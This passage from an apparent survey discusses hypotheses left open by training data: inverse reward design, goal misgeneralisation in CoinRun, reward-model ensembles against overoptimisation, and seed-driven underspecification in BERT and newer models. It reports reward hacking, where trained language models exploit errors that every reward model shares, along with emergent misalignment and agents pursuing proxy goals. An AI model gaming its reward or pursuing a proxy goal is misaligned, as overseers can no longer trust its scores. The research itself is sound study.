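| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.104 | +4.0% |
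| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.322 | +1.8% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −4.5% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.25 | −47.5% |

Anyone who measured only between 0.01 and 1 would find errors below 5%, which the agent's pruning rule counts as a good fit.

The power law was most likely missing from the pool. If the agent had been comparing the two laws, it should have preferred the power law, which fits at least as well with one parameter fewer. The power law was probably not one of the nine textbook laws, because the agent passed every run on the reactions those laws describe with the same number of measurements. It therefore had to come from the language model, which either did not propose it in time or gave its parameters unsuitable ranges.

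This is the M-open problem that the unmeasured molecule caused in cell signalling. The agent's weights add up to one over the laws in its current pool, leaving no weight for "none of these". Suppose the made-up pool contains only two saturating laws, which predict rates of 5.2 and 5.3 at a concentration of 100, where the true rate is 10. The two laws almost agree there, so the agent has little reason to take a measurement that would produce a large error in the predictive check. The check can therefore reveal a missing hypothesis only where the agent has measured, and the disagreement score does not send the agent to places where all the listed laws are wrong in the same way.

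Similarly, for one patient in the glucose benchmark, disagreement between models made up 38% of the uncertainty in the glucose forecast after two episodes and less than 0.001% after six, when a single model had 99.81% of the weight. But the simulator has 13 hidden variables and the agent's models can have at most six, so none of them can match it exactly. The 99.81% therefore shows that this model beat the others in the pool, and is not the probability that it is correct.

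LLM-AutoSciLab's success on fractal kinetics does not show that it had solved this problem, because with few measurements it tended to choose power laws in all seven inputs, and the true law happened to be a power law. Its formula also included weak effects of temperature and acidity that the true law lacks. For a reaction with an inhibitor and a different temperature effect, it again chose a power law, with temperature raised to the power 25.8, and its error was 0.750. Murphy's agent passed the test on that reaction with an error of 0.033, though its law also had superfluous factors. The two systems start from different lists of hypotheses, so they miss different things.

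### Who supplies the missing hypothesis

LLM-AutoSciLab also looks for experiments on which its candidates disagree, but without Bayesian weights. A small language model produces many candidates, a larger one turns them into a main hypothesis and some alternatives, and the system runs experiments where their predictions differ most. To decide how far to trust a law, the system refits it to random resamples of the data and checks whether the results agree. This catches laws that depend on one or two odd measurements. Resampling would not help with the red cubes and blue eggs, because the colour rule and the shape rule both fit every resample perfectly.

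In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026), Wahl, Schenk and colleagues work with a fixed dataset and do not choose experiments. Their method, ModelSMC, keeps a population of simulator programs, weights each by its marginal likelihood, copies those with high weights, and has a language model revise them. They prove that an idealised version converges on the true posterior as the population grows, provided the language model has some chance of writing every program with a non-zero posterior probability. The prior is the language model's own distribution over programs, so a program it would never write starts with a probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise it. The guarantee is useful for spotting errors in the search, but it doesn't cover a true law that the language model would never write.

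A third system, PiEvo, reacts to individual surprises. *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2026) gives each result an anomaly score of 1 − e^(−z), where z is the distance between the result and the best current principle's prediction, in standard deviations. A result two standard deviations away scores 0.86. When a score exceeds a threshold, a language model proposes a new principle, and the system adopts it only if it explains the whole record better. Unlike a median, this score can respond to one informative failure, but it also produces more false alarms. Like Murphy's check, it is limited to reacting after a surprise has occurred.

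### The same idea with neural networks

Experiments can be chosen by disagreement even when the hypotheses are not written-out laws. *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses small recurrent neural networks, which update a memory at each step, as the rival hypotheses. The unknown system is a simulated learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and sometimes gets a reward. An experiment is a schedule, fixed in advance, of which options will give a reward on each trial.

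ATLAS simulates the learner's choices with each network and measures how much better that network predicts them than each of the others does. The disagreement score is the average of this gap over all pairs of networks. For the colour and shape rules, the score is about 5.4 bits for the blue cube and zero for both the red cube and the object in the dark. Mutual information is on a different scale, with 0.86 bits for the blue cube, but it ranks the objects in the same order.

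Éltető and colleagues first tried the score on pairs of learners that differed only in how fast they learned. For one pair, the search found a schedule that rewarded one option, then both, then only the other, and then reversed the sequence. In all ten runs, it also left out a single reward at one point because the omission made the two learners' choices diverge. In the full test, ATLAS needed only a fifth to a tenth as many experiments as random rewards did to recover two kinds of learner. It also predicted their behaviour in new experiments and found which internal variables affected which.

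The scoring method also works for networks because it needs only their predictions. Building the list of hypotheses is harder, because two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points can disagree without representing different explanations. ATLAS therefore trains networks with a penalty on each internal variable and connection they use, which leaves them with a few variables that a person can read as a diagram. It trains many of these networks from scratch in every cycle, with different penalties and starting points, and favours those that predict held-out experiments well.

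The M-open problem also arises here. Éltető and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random experiments did better than chosen ones, because the search relied on a wrong set of models and kept selecting uninformative conditions. Their own tests used two simulated learners that networks of this type had already recovered, so the five- to tenfold saving may not hold for a learner that no network in the group can represent. The benefit can vanish even with suitable models. Murphy found that experiments chosen by disagreement did no better than random ones on a task of locating hidden signal sources.

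### Mechanisms that experiments cannot separate

Murphy scores the agent on its predictions rather than on whether it found the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can predict the same results for every available intervention. Suppose a dose of some substance passes through two tanks in a row, one that drains quickly and one that drains slowly. For any pattern of doses, the flow out of the second tank is the same whichever tank comes first. The two hypotheses about the order therefore have zero disagreement on every experiment that varies only the dose, and both predict the results correctly. They diverge only under a new kind of intervention, such as blocking the first tank's outlet for a minute.

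Murphy suggests a variant of the agent that would distinguish between two laws only if they imply different answers to the questions that matter. This would require fewer experiments, but the list of questions would have to cover the blocked outlet.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents can find hidden mechanisms in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. Some worlds contain invisible particles that pull on the visible ones, and others have extra dimensions. Agents release test particles, watch where they go, and then submit a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. To pass, an agent needs accurate predictions and an explanation that another language model scores highly against an expert's rubric.

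The best of eleven models passed about half the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to uncover hidden structure. Newer models may well pass more. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model fitting the data without revising its underlying picture of the world. They also cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who analyzed agents' written reasoning in eight scientific fields and found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases, sometimes even when their final answer was right.

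Murphy's design protects against some of this, because numerical code updates the weights whether or not the language model responds to a result. It protects less against missing structure, because an invisible particle gets no weight until the language model proposes one.

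## An explicit reward posterior and a trained policy in unfamiliar settings

The hypotheses so far have described how some part of the world works, such as which protein acts on which, but a hypothesis can also describe what a person wants. In reinforcement learning, a system looks for behaviour that earns the most reward, a number that scores what the system does. Two ways of assigning reward can favour the same behaviour in every situation the designer has tried, but different behaviour in a new one.

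### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. When the robot encounters lava, it may drive straight through if it follows the reward literally, because the reward has no penalty for lava.

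Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the reward Alice had in mind. It scores a route by counting features, such as steps on dirt, grass and lava, and multiplying each count by a weight. If w stands for the true weights and w̃ for the weights Alice wrote, the likelihood of the written weights is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes the robot would take on the training map if it followed w̃, so w·φ̃ is the average true reward of those routes. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Suppose β is 1, and the true weights give −2 to a route along the dirt and −5 to a route over the grass. Alice is then e³, or about 20, times as likely to write a reward that sends the robot along the dirt as one that sends it over the grass.

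Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written. Computing it exactly would require planning routes for all of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. They either sample some of the possible rewards or treat the routes planned under the written reward as if Alice had demonstrated them.

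The training map contains no lava, so the lava count is zero under the written reward and every alternative. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior, whatever number Alice wrote. The training map can't distinguish rewards that punish lava, ignore it or favour it, just as a million ordinary objects can't distinguish the colour rule from the shape rule. One labelled blue cube would nearly settle the choice between those two rules, but driving onto lava would not help the robot determine the lava weight, because it never observes the true reward.

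### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Maximising the average reward would discard this information, because averaging the reward over the posterior gives the same result as using the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw several samples of the weights from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case score across the samples. In this made-up example, each step on dirt scores −1, and the sampled weights for lava are +5, 0 and −5.

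| Route | Lava +5 | Lava 0 | Lava −5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps on dirt, one on lava | 3 | −2 | −7 | −2 | −7 |
| Five steps on dirt | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The average favours the lava, and the worst case favours the detour.

However, the worst case depends on the reference point for the scores. If we measure every route relative to the one through the lava, that route scores 0 under all three weights, while the detour scores −8, −3 and 2. The cautious planner would then choose the lava, although Alice's wishes and the map haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared three reference points. The best was the average feature count from the training map, which makes familiar behaviour the default, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

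They also found that taking the worst weights separately at each step was much more robust than taking them once for the whole route. If the map contained both lava and ice, a whole-route planner would need a single sample in which both were bad to avoid both, while a step-by-step planner could avoid them even if lava was bad in one sample and ice in another.

### Lava without a lava feature

The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a yes-or-no feature for every terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one sensor read some cells as the target while the other read them as grass. In both versions, robots that planned with the posterior entered lava less often than robots that followed the written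 reward. When the sensors conflicted, the robots that planned with the posterior headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

The main objection is that the designer supplies most of the answer by including a lava feature, since a designer who knew enough to include one could simply have penalised lava. More generally, reward functions can differ in how they score lava only if their features distinguish lava from everything else.

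The best reply comes from a harder version with no lava feature. Each cell produces 50 numbers whose distribution depends on a hidden terrain type. To write a reward, Alice takes 1,000 sample readings from dirt, grass and target cells and fits a linear formula that should give 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and 1 for the target. Lava's readings have a different pattern. Many sets of 50 weights lead to the same behaviour on the familiar terrains but give lava very different scores, so the cautious planner avoids it. The results closely matched those of the version with a lava feature. The robot can therefore avoid lava without having a concept of it, as long as lava affects something the robot measures.

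This reply fails if an earlier step discards the measurement before the reward is computed. In another version of the experiment, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used only the classifier's output. Every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward could represent what Alice wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes only that Bayesian inference over the rewards is feasible, which allows non-linear rewards. But the set of rewards must still contain a reward close to the true one, so the M-open problem remains.

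Adding more raw measurements can also make a robot too cautious. A robot that avoids lava because it is uncertain of the lava's value will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. Raw readings also change for harmless reasons, such as different lighting. With a wide enough prior, worst-case planning could behave like the novelty detector that flagged the big red cube along with the blue one.

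### A coin at the end of the level

In Lavaland, the designer left something out of the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) showed that a neural network can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. The paper used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The agent is a neural network that turns the pixels on the screen into a probability for each action, a mapping called a policy.

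In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" described what earned points equally well. When the coin was later moved to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

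The agent's success rate understates the problem, since the coin often lies on its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it survived longer. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent hit the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

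Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the test levels. These levels serve the same purpose as a labelled blue cube, but a few are not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, they had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the mouse stopped heading for the corner.

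*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare cases may not correct a policy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in 1% of training levels. A policy with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may return it. The paper's alternative is to train on the levels with the most regret (the gap between the policy's score and the best achievable score). If the mouse ignores the cheese, an adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse can no longer score well by ignoring it.

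They proved that a policy close to optimal in this sense has low regret under any shift among the available levels. In their grid worlds, existing training methods of this type did better than training on ordinary random levels, but did not always succeed. The approach also needs a correct reward in the levels where the goals diverge. Inverse reward design considers the worst reward for a given map. Regret-based training keeps the reward fixed and considers the worst map, so it can correct a policy that ignores a moved coin, but not Alice's failure to think of lava.

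### Why the policy gives no warning

An explicit model that included both CoinRun goals would reveal the conflict as soon as the coin moved. Taking the coin is worth 10 under "get the coin" and 0 under "go to the end", while running past it is worth 0 under the first goal and 10 under the second. Worst-case planning would not resolve this conflict if touching the coin ends the level, as it does in training, because no route satisfies both goals and the worst case is 0 either way. In Lavaland, by contrast, there was a detour that was acceptable under every plausible reward.

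The trained policy does not reveal the conflict, because its output expresses uncertainty about actions rather than goals. In training, both goals called for moving right, so the policy could become confident about moving right without learning which goal was correct. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) checked five measures of the policy's uncertainty, including entropy, on levels with moved coins. The measures rarely gave a warning at the coin itself. Most warnings came at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, after the agent had already made its mistake.

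An anomaly detector that used the network's internal features gave warnings throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between the warnings and the coin. They also used the warnings to decide when an expert should take over, but no method did better than calling the expert at random.

To find out why, they trained a second network on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Given the screen, it called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the first agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one. They suspect that the features do not represent the coin at all. This is plausible but not certain, because the second network had also learned to call the expert near ledges, which worked well and made locating the coin less necessary.

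If they are right, the agent resembles the robot whose classifier had no category for lava. The coin appears in the pixels, but training did not require the network to represent it separately from the end of the level. A detector that reads only the later features would then be unable to distinguish the two.

The agent's other main component, the critic, doesn't help either. During training, it estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. Langosco and colleagues found that these estimates were highest near the end wall and that a coin made no clear difference to them. They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value reaching the wall. Comparing the two would reveal a divergence, but only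 after the agent had passed the coin.

An observer can compute an explicit posterior over the rewards that would explain such a network's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid world and found a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong place was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for an agent that was lost. They consider the method impractical for large environments. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) approximates a posterior over rewards for language models. A wide posterior means that many rewards fit the observed behaviour. An observer who had watched CoinRun agents only on training levels would get a posterior that included both the coin and the end of the level. That would be an accurate warning that the behaviour fits both goals, but it would not show which one the agent had learned.

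### Several reward models for one language model

Developers of language models also must infer a reward from limited evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kinds of response, the language model learns to produce more of them, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

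Several reward models trained on the same comparisons can stand in for samples from a posterior, as ensembles of classifiers do in other tasks. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) makes the link explicit by replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here are made-up scores from five reward models, with λ at 0.5:

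| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two cautious rules reject the response that only one model overrates. No rule rejects the response that all of them overrate.

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained ensembles of five smaller ones on its preferences. They first tested "best-of-n" selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores did not prevent overoptimisation when the training data included those wrong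 labels. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and combining them with a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from human annotators. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. On a summarisation task, the 25 largest reward models predicted human preferences with about 71% accuracy, and their accuracies varied by less than a percentage point. Yet two models pretrained with different seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The test scores did not reveal this disagreement, a pattern D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

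The disagreement made ensembles useful, especially when their members differed in pretraining. In best-of-n selection on the summaries, a larger reward model compared the selected response with one from the original model. It scored the selected response higher 90% of the time when the ensemble's members differed in pretraining, 87.3% when they shared it, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used for selection.

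Combining the scores also required a common zero point, as in Lavaland. Human comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. The lowest score in an ensemble could then come from the model with the lowest constant rather than the one that rates the response worst relative to other responses. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training the models so that the two scores in each pair add up to roughly zero.

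### Errors that every member shares

Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that every ensemble member rewarded. One was writing answers as lists, which made up about 8% of answers in the human preference data but roughly 50% of the trained assistant's answers, although annotators had shown no preference for them. Models trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied more of the source, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

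They suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far away, where all the members may extrapolate the same way. An ensemble contains only the rewards that training reached, whereas the prior over lava weights in inverse reward design contained −5 whether or not any training run would have produced it. Networks with different random seeds can also share a bias, such as the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found.

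Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If an ensemble gives every list a high score, lists may really be better, or every member may overrate them by the same amount. Both explanations predict the same scores, so disagreement within the ensemble cannot distinguish them.

They also worked out how much extra members help. If each member's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u, then for J members

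variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u),

where disagreement here means the variance of the members' scores. The shared part c does not appear in the second line. If both parts have a variance of 1, five members are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2.

Searching through more candidate responses makes the remaining error worse. If errors are normally distributed, Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how much the ensemble overrates the winning response, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The bound is about 2.4 standard deviations of the ensemble's error for 16 candidates and 4.3 for 12,500. A small shared error that hardly affects ordinary accuracy can therefore matter a lot once a language model has searched for responses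 that exploit it.

Other experiments are consistent with this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluator models supplied the reward for training a language model on maths problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which used three reward models, found that keeping a model close to its original behaviour while it first trains on fixed data can increase reward hacking when it later trains on its own outputs.

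Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this outside measure looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. They recommend using two measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because a second language model from the same family may miss the same errors.

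## Retraining networks and resampling language models

The simplest way to look for rival rules a network could have learned is to retrain it with a new random seed and see where the copies' outputs differ. With language models, it takes less compute to give one trained model the same request several times and compare the answers. Both methods reveal some rival rules, but neither can reveal one that is missing from every copy or every answer.

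### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a narrower task. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

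The training examples fit at least two rules. Under the syntactic rule, whether one sentence follows from another depends on who did what to whom. Under the overlap rule, a sentence follows from any sentence that contains all its words. A sentence usually shares many words with one it follows from, so the overlap rule scores well on ordinary examples. The rules diverge on a pair such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

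On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies had therefore learned noticeably different rules, which the standard test barely detected.

The difference also appears in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that grouped the same 100 copies by which region of low training error they lay in. These groups almost exactly matched those based on performance on the overlap sentences, so the rival rules seem to occupy separate regions of weights, as the colour and shape rules did.

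Small differences between copies are weaker evidence. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning a BERT of the same size 1,000 times on another language task. The error rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated figure for an unlimited test set was only 0.21, so most of the variation came from the particular examples in the test set. For a larger BERT the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from differences between the copies. A spread from 0% to 66% is far too wide to result from the choice of test examples.

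D'Amour and colleagues turned retraining into a general test for underspecification. They retrain a model with small changes, such as a new seed, and confirm that the copies do equally well on ordinary test data. Then they compare the copies on a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to probe one kind of behaviour. They look for variation between copies that is large, hard to predict from the ordinary test score, and systematic enough to rule out chance.

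"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" found, in every application it tested, that retrained copies of a model could perform alike on familiar kinds of data but differently on unfamiliar ones. The accuracy of fifty copies of an image classifier had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. Two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs that showed familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Pretraining on a much larger set of images reduced these figures to 6% and 25%. Two copies of a model for detecting eye disease had almost identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on images from four familiar types of camera, but their calibration clearly differed on images from a fifth type that had not appeared in training.

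For language, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then measured how strongly each fine-tuned model's associations of professions with men or women correlated with US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's accuracy gave little indication of its correlation.

D'Amour and colleagues call retraining a conservative indicator. Disagreement between copies shows that the data left some behaviour open, but the copies may also agree on behaviour the data didn't settle, if something else led them all to the same solution.

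### Seeds in newer models

The BERT results are old, and researchers rarely repeat the experiments on large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning. A recent benchmark, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. It covers 104 combinations of models and datasets with one seed each, so its error bars don't include the variation between runs.

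When researchers have repeated fine-tuning, the results have varied less than in McCoy's experiment, but enough to matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model on each dataset five times. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's score for harmful responses ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote.

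Models with similar average scores can also disagree about individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned five copies of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on each of 13 language tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the copies had almost the same accuracy, about 85%, but two copies gave different answers to 5% of the questions. On a task about word meanings, they differed on 21%. These were ordinary test examples, so the figures are weak evidence of how the copies would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

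In the most informative recent experiment, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. The pretraining text consisted of statements about geometric relations between 5,175 cities, such as distances, but never gave a city's coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups.

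The models' final pretraining losses (a measure of prediction error) all lay within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind barely distinguished the models, since many that failed on mixed groups did well there. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, and only models near the boundary between strong and weak varied much across seeds. Repeating only the fine-tuning, as McCoy and colleagues did, can therefore miss rival hypotheses that depend on the pretraining seed.

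Yang and Park also found that models with similar outputs could differ in what they were able to learn next. They trained two weak models to imitate a strong model's predictions on the pretraining text. The outputs became more alike, but accuracy on mixed groups stayed at about 7% after fine-tuning. When they trained the weak models to copy the strong model's internal representation of the cities, accuracy rose to about 28%. Comparing outputs on familiar text would not have revealed this difference. The main task is artificial, although copying representations also worked in two language models trained on ordinary text (160 million and 410 million parameters).

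Varying the training doesn't always produce a useful alternative. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a solution that fitted the data equally well but left the model better aligned, and found no strong example. Such a solution may not exist for that task, or changing the schedule may be a poor way to find it.

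### When every copy makes the same mistake

One practical use of retraining is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The disagreement calculation from the blue cube example applies directly, with the networks in place of the list of hypotheses. D'Amour and colleagues note that deep ensembles are effective at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and reducing confidence in predictions about them.

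The 100 copies of BERT share their pretrained weights, so they are less varied than a full deep ensemble, but they show where the method works and where it fails. The table's accuracies come from McCoy and colleagues. Its disagreement values are calculated as if each copy gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.98 and the average accuracy applied to every pair of that type.

| First sentence → second sentence | Does the second follow? | Accuracy across copies | Average accuracy | Disagreement (bits) |
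|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | Yes | 99–100% | 100% | 0 |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | No | 0–4% | 1% | 0.05 |
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | No | 0–66% | 19% | 0.59 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | No | 4–76% | 41% | 0.84 |

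The copies disagree clearly on the pair about the judge and the manager, but hardly at all on the pair about the senators and the managers, where nearly every copy is wrong. A user who saw only the disagreement could hardly distinguish that second pair from the one about the authors, where nearly every copy is right. The same kind of failure occurs on the standard test, where all 100 copies mislabeled the same 526 of 9,815 examples, although the dataset's own labels for some of these are arguably wrong.

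As with the reward models, copies trained from different seeds still share an architecture, training data and a training method, and these favour the same easy rule. Some researchers therefore train the members of an ensemble to differ.

A Bayesian neural network samples weights from a posterior, so it includes settings that ordinary training would not reach, but these can make its predictions worse when the inputs change. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. In a simple network, the weights attached to them have no effect on the training predictions, so their posterior is the same as their prior, like the weight for lava in inverse reward design. If noise later brightens the corners, each sampled network multiplies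 that noise by random weights. Ordinary training pushes such weights towards zero, so the network ignores the corners. On heavily pixelated photographs, a Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and an ordinary one 69%, although the Bayesian network had been over five percentage points better on clean photographs. Better priors recovered much of the lost accuracy in other tests. But a broad posterior over weights mostly adds arbitrary reactions to unfamiliar pixels, which are of little use for finding a meaningful rival hypothesis such as the syntactic rule. Deep ensembles cope better with the noise because all their members ignore the corners, but this also means they would all miss any useful information there.

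### Asking one language model several times

Users usually can't afford to retrain a large language model, but they can send it the same request again at little cost. A language model normally samples each piece of its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different answers. Several methods for finding unclear requests rely on this variation. They assume that if a request has two reasonable interpretations, some answers will follow one and some the other.

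In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested the assumption on programming tasks. One task asks for a function that finds the largest value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The description doesn't say whether decimals count, so the answer for the list 3, "apple", 7.5 could be 7.5 or 3. The task's hidden tests required the largest whole number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote a function that finds the largest number of any kind.

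Their algorithm compares programs by their outputs, since two programs can look different and behave identically. It samples a program from the language model and runs it on a set of test inputs. It then samples more programs, one at a time, and checks whether each gives the same outputs as the first. If any output differs, the algorithm has found a second interpretation and stops. If it reaches its limit, usually ten programs, without finding a difference, Richter and Papadakis call the result semantic collapse.

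Ten matching programs are limited evidence that no other interpretation would appear. To be confident, with an error rate of δ, that a new program would behave differently with a probability of at most ε, the number of matching samples has to be

k = log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up.

With ten samples and δ at 0.05, ε is about 0.26, so an interpretation that the model produces a quarter of the time could still be missed. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks in one of their benchmarks, compared with about $13 for ten samples.

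The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all since overtaken by newer models. The tasks came from MBPP (short problems for beginners), HumanEval (small Python functions) and LiveCodeBench (competition problems). Each benchmark also has versions with deliberately unclear descriptions. For MBPP, these descriptions are ambiguous, self-contradictory or missing a requirement.

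Unclear descriptions made the programs more varied on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance that two programs would differ on a random test input rose by a factor of about 2.8. But with ten samples, all the programs for a task still behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of the unclear MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of description. With 25 samples, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%.

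Collapse is harmless if the shared interpretation is the one the user wanted, and harmful if every program is wrong. The sampled programs look equally consistent either way. For GPT-4.1-mini and ten samples, subtracting the harmful cases from the total gives the following rates:

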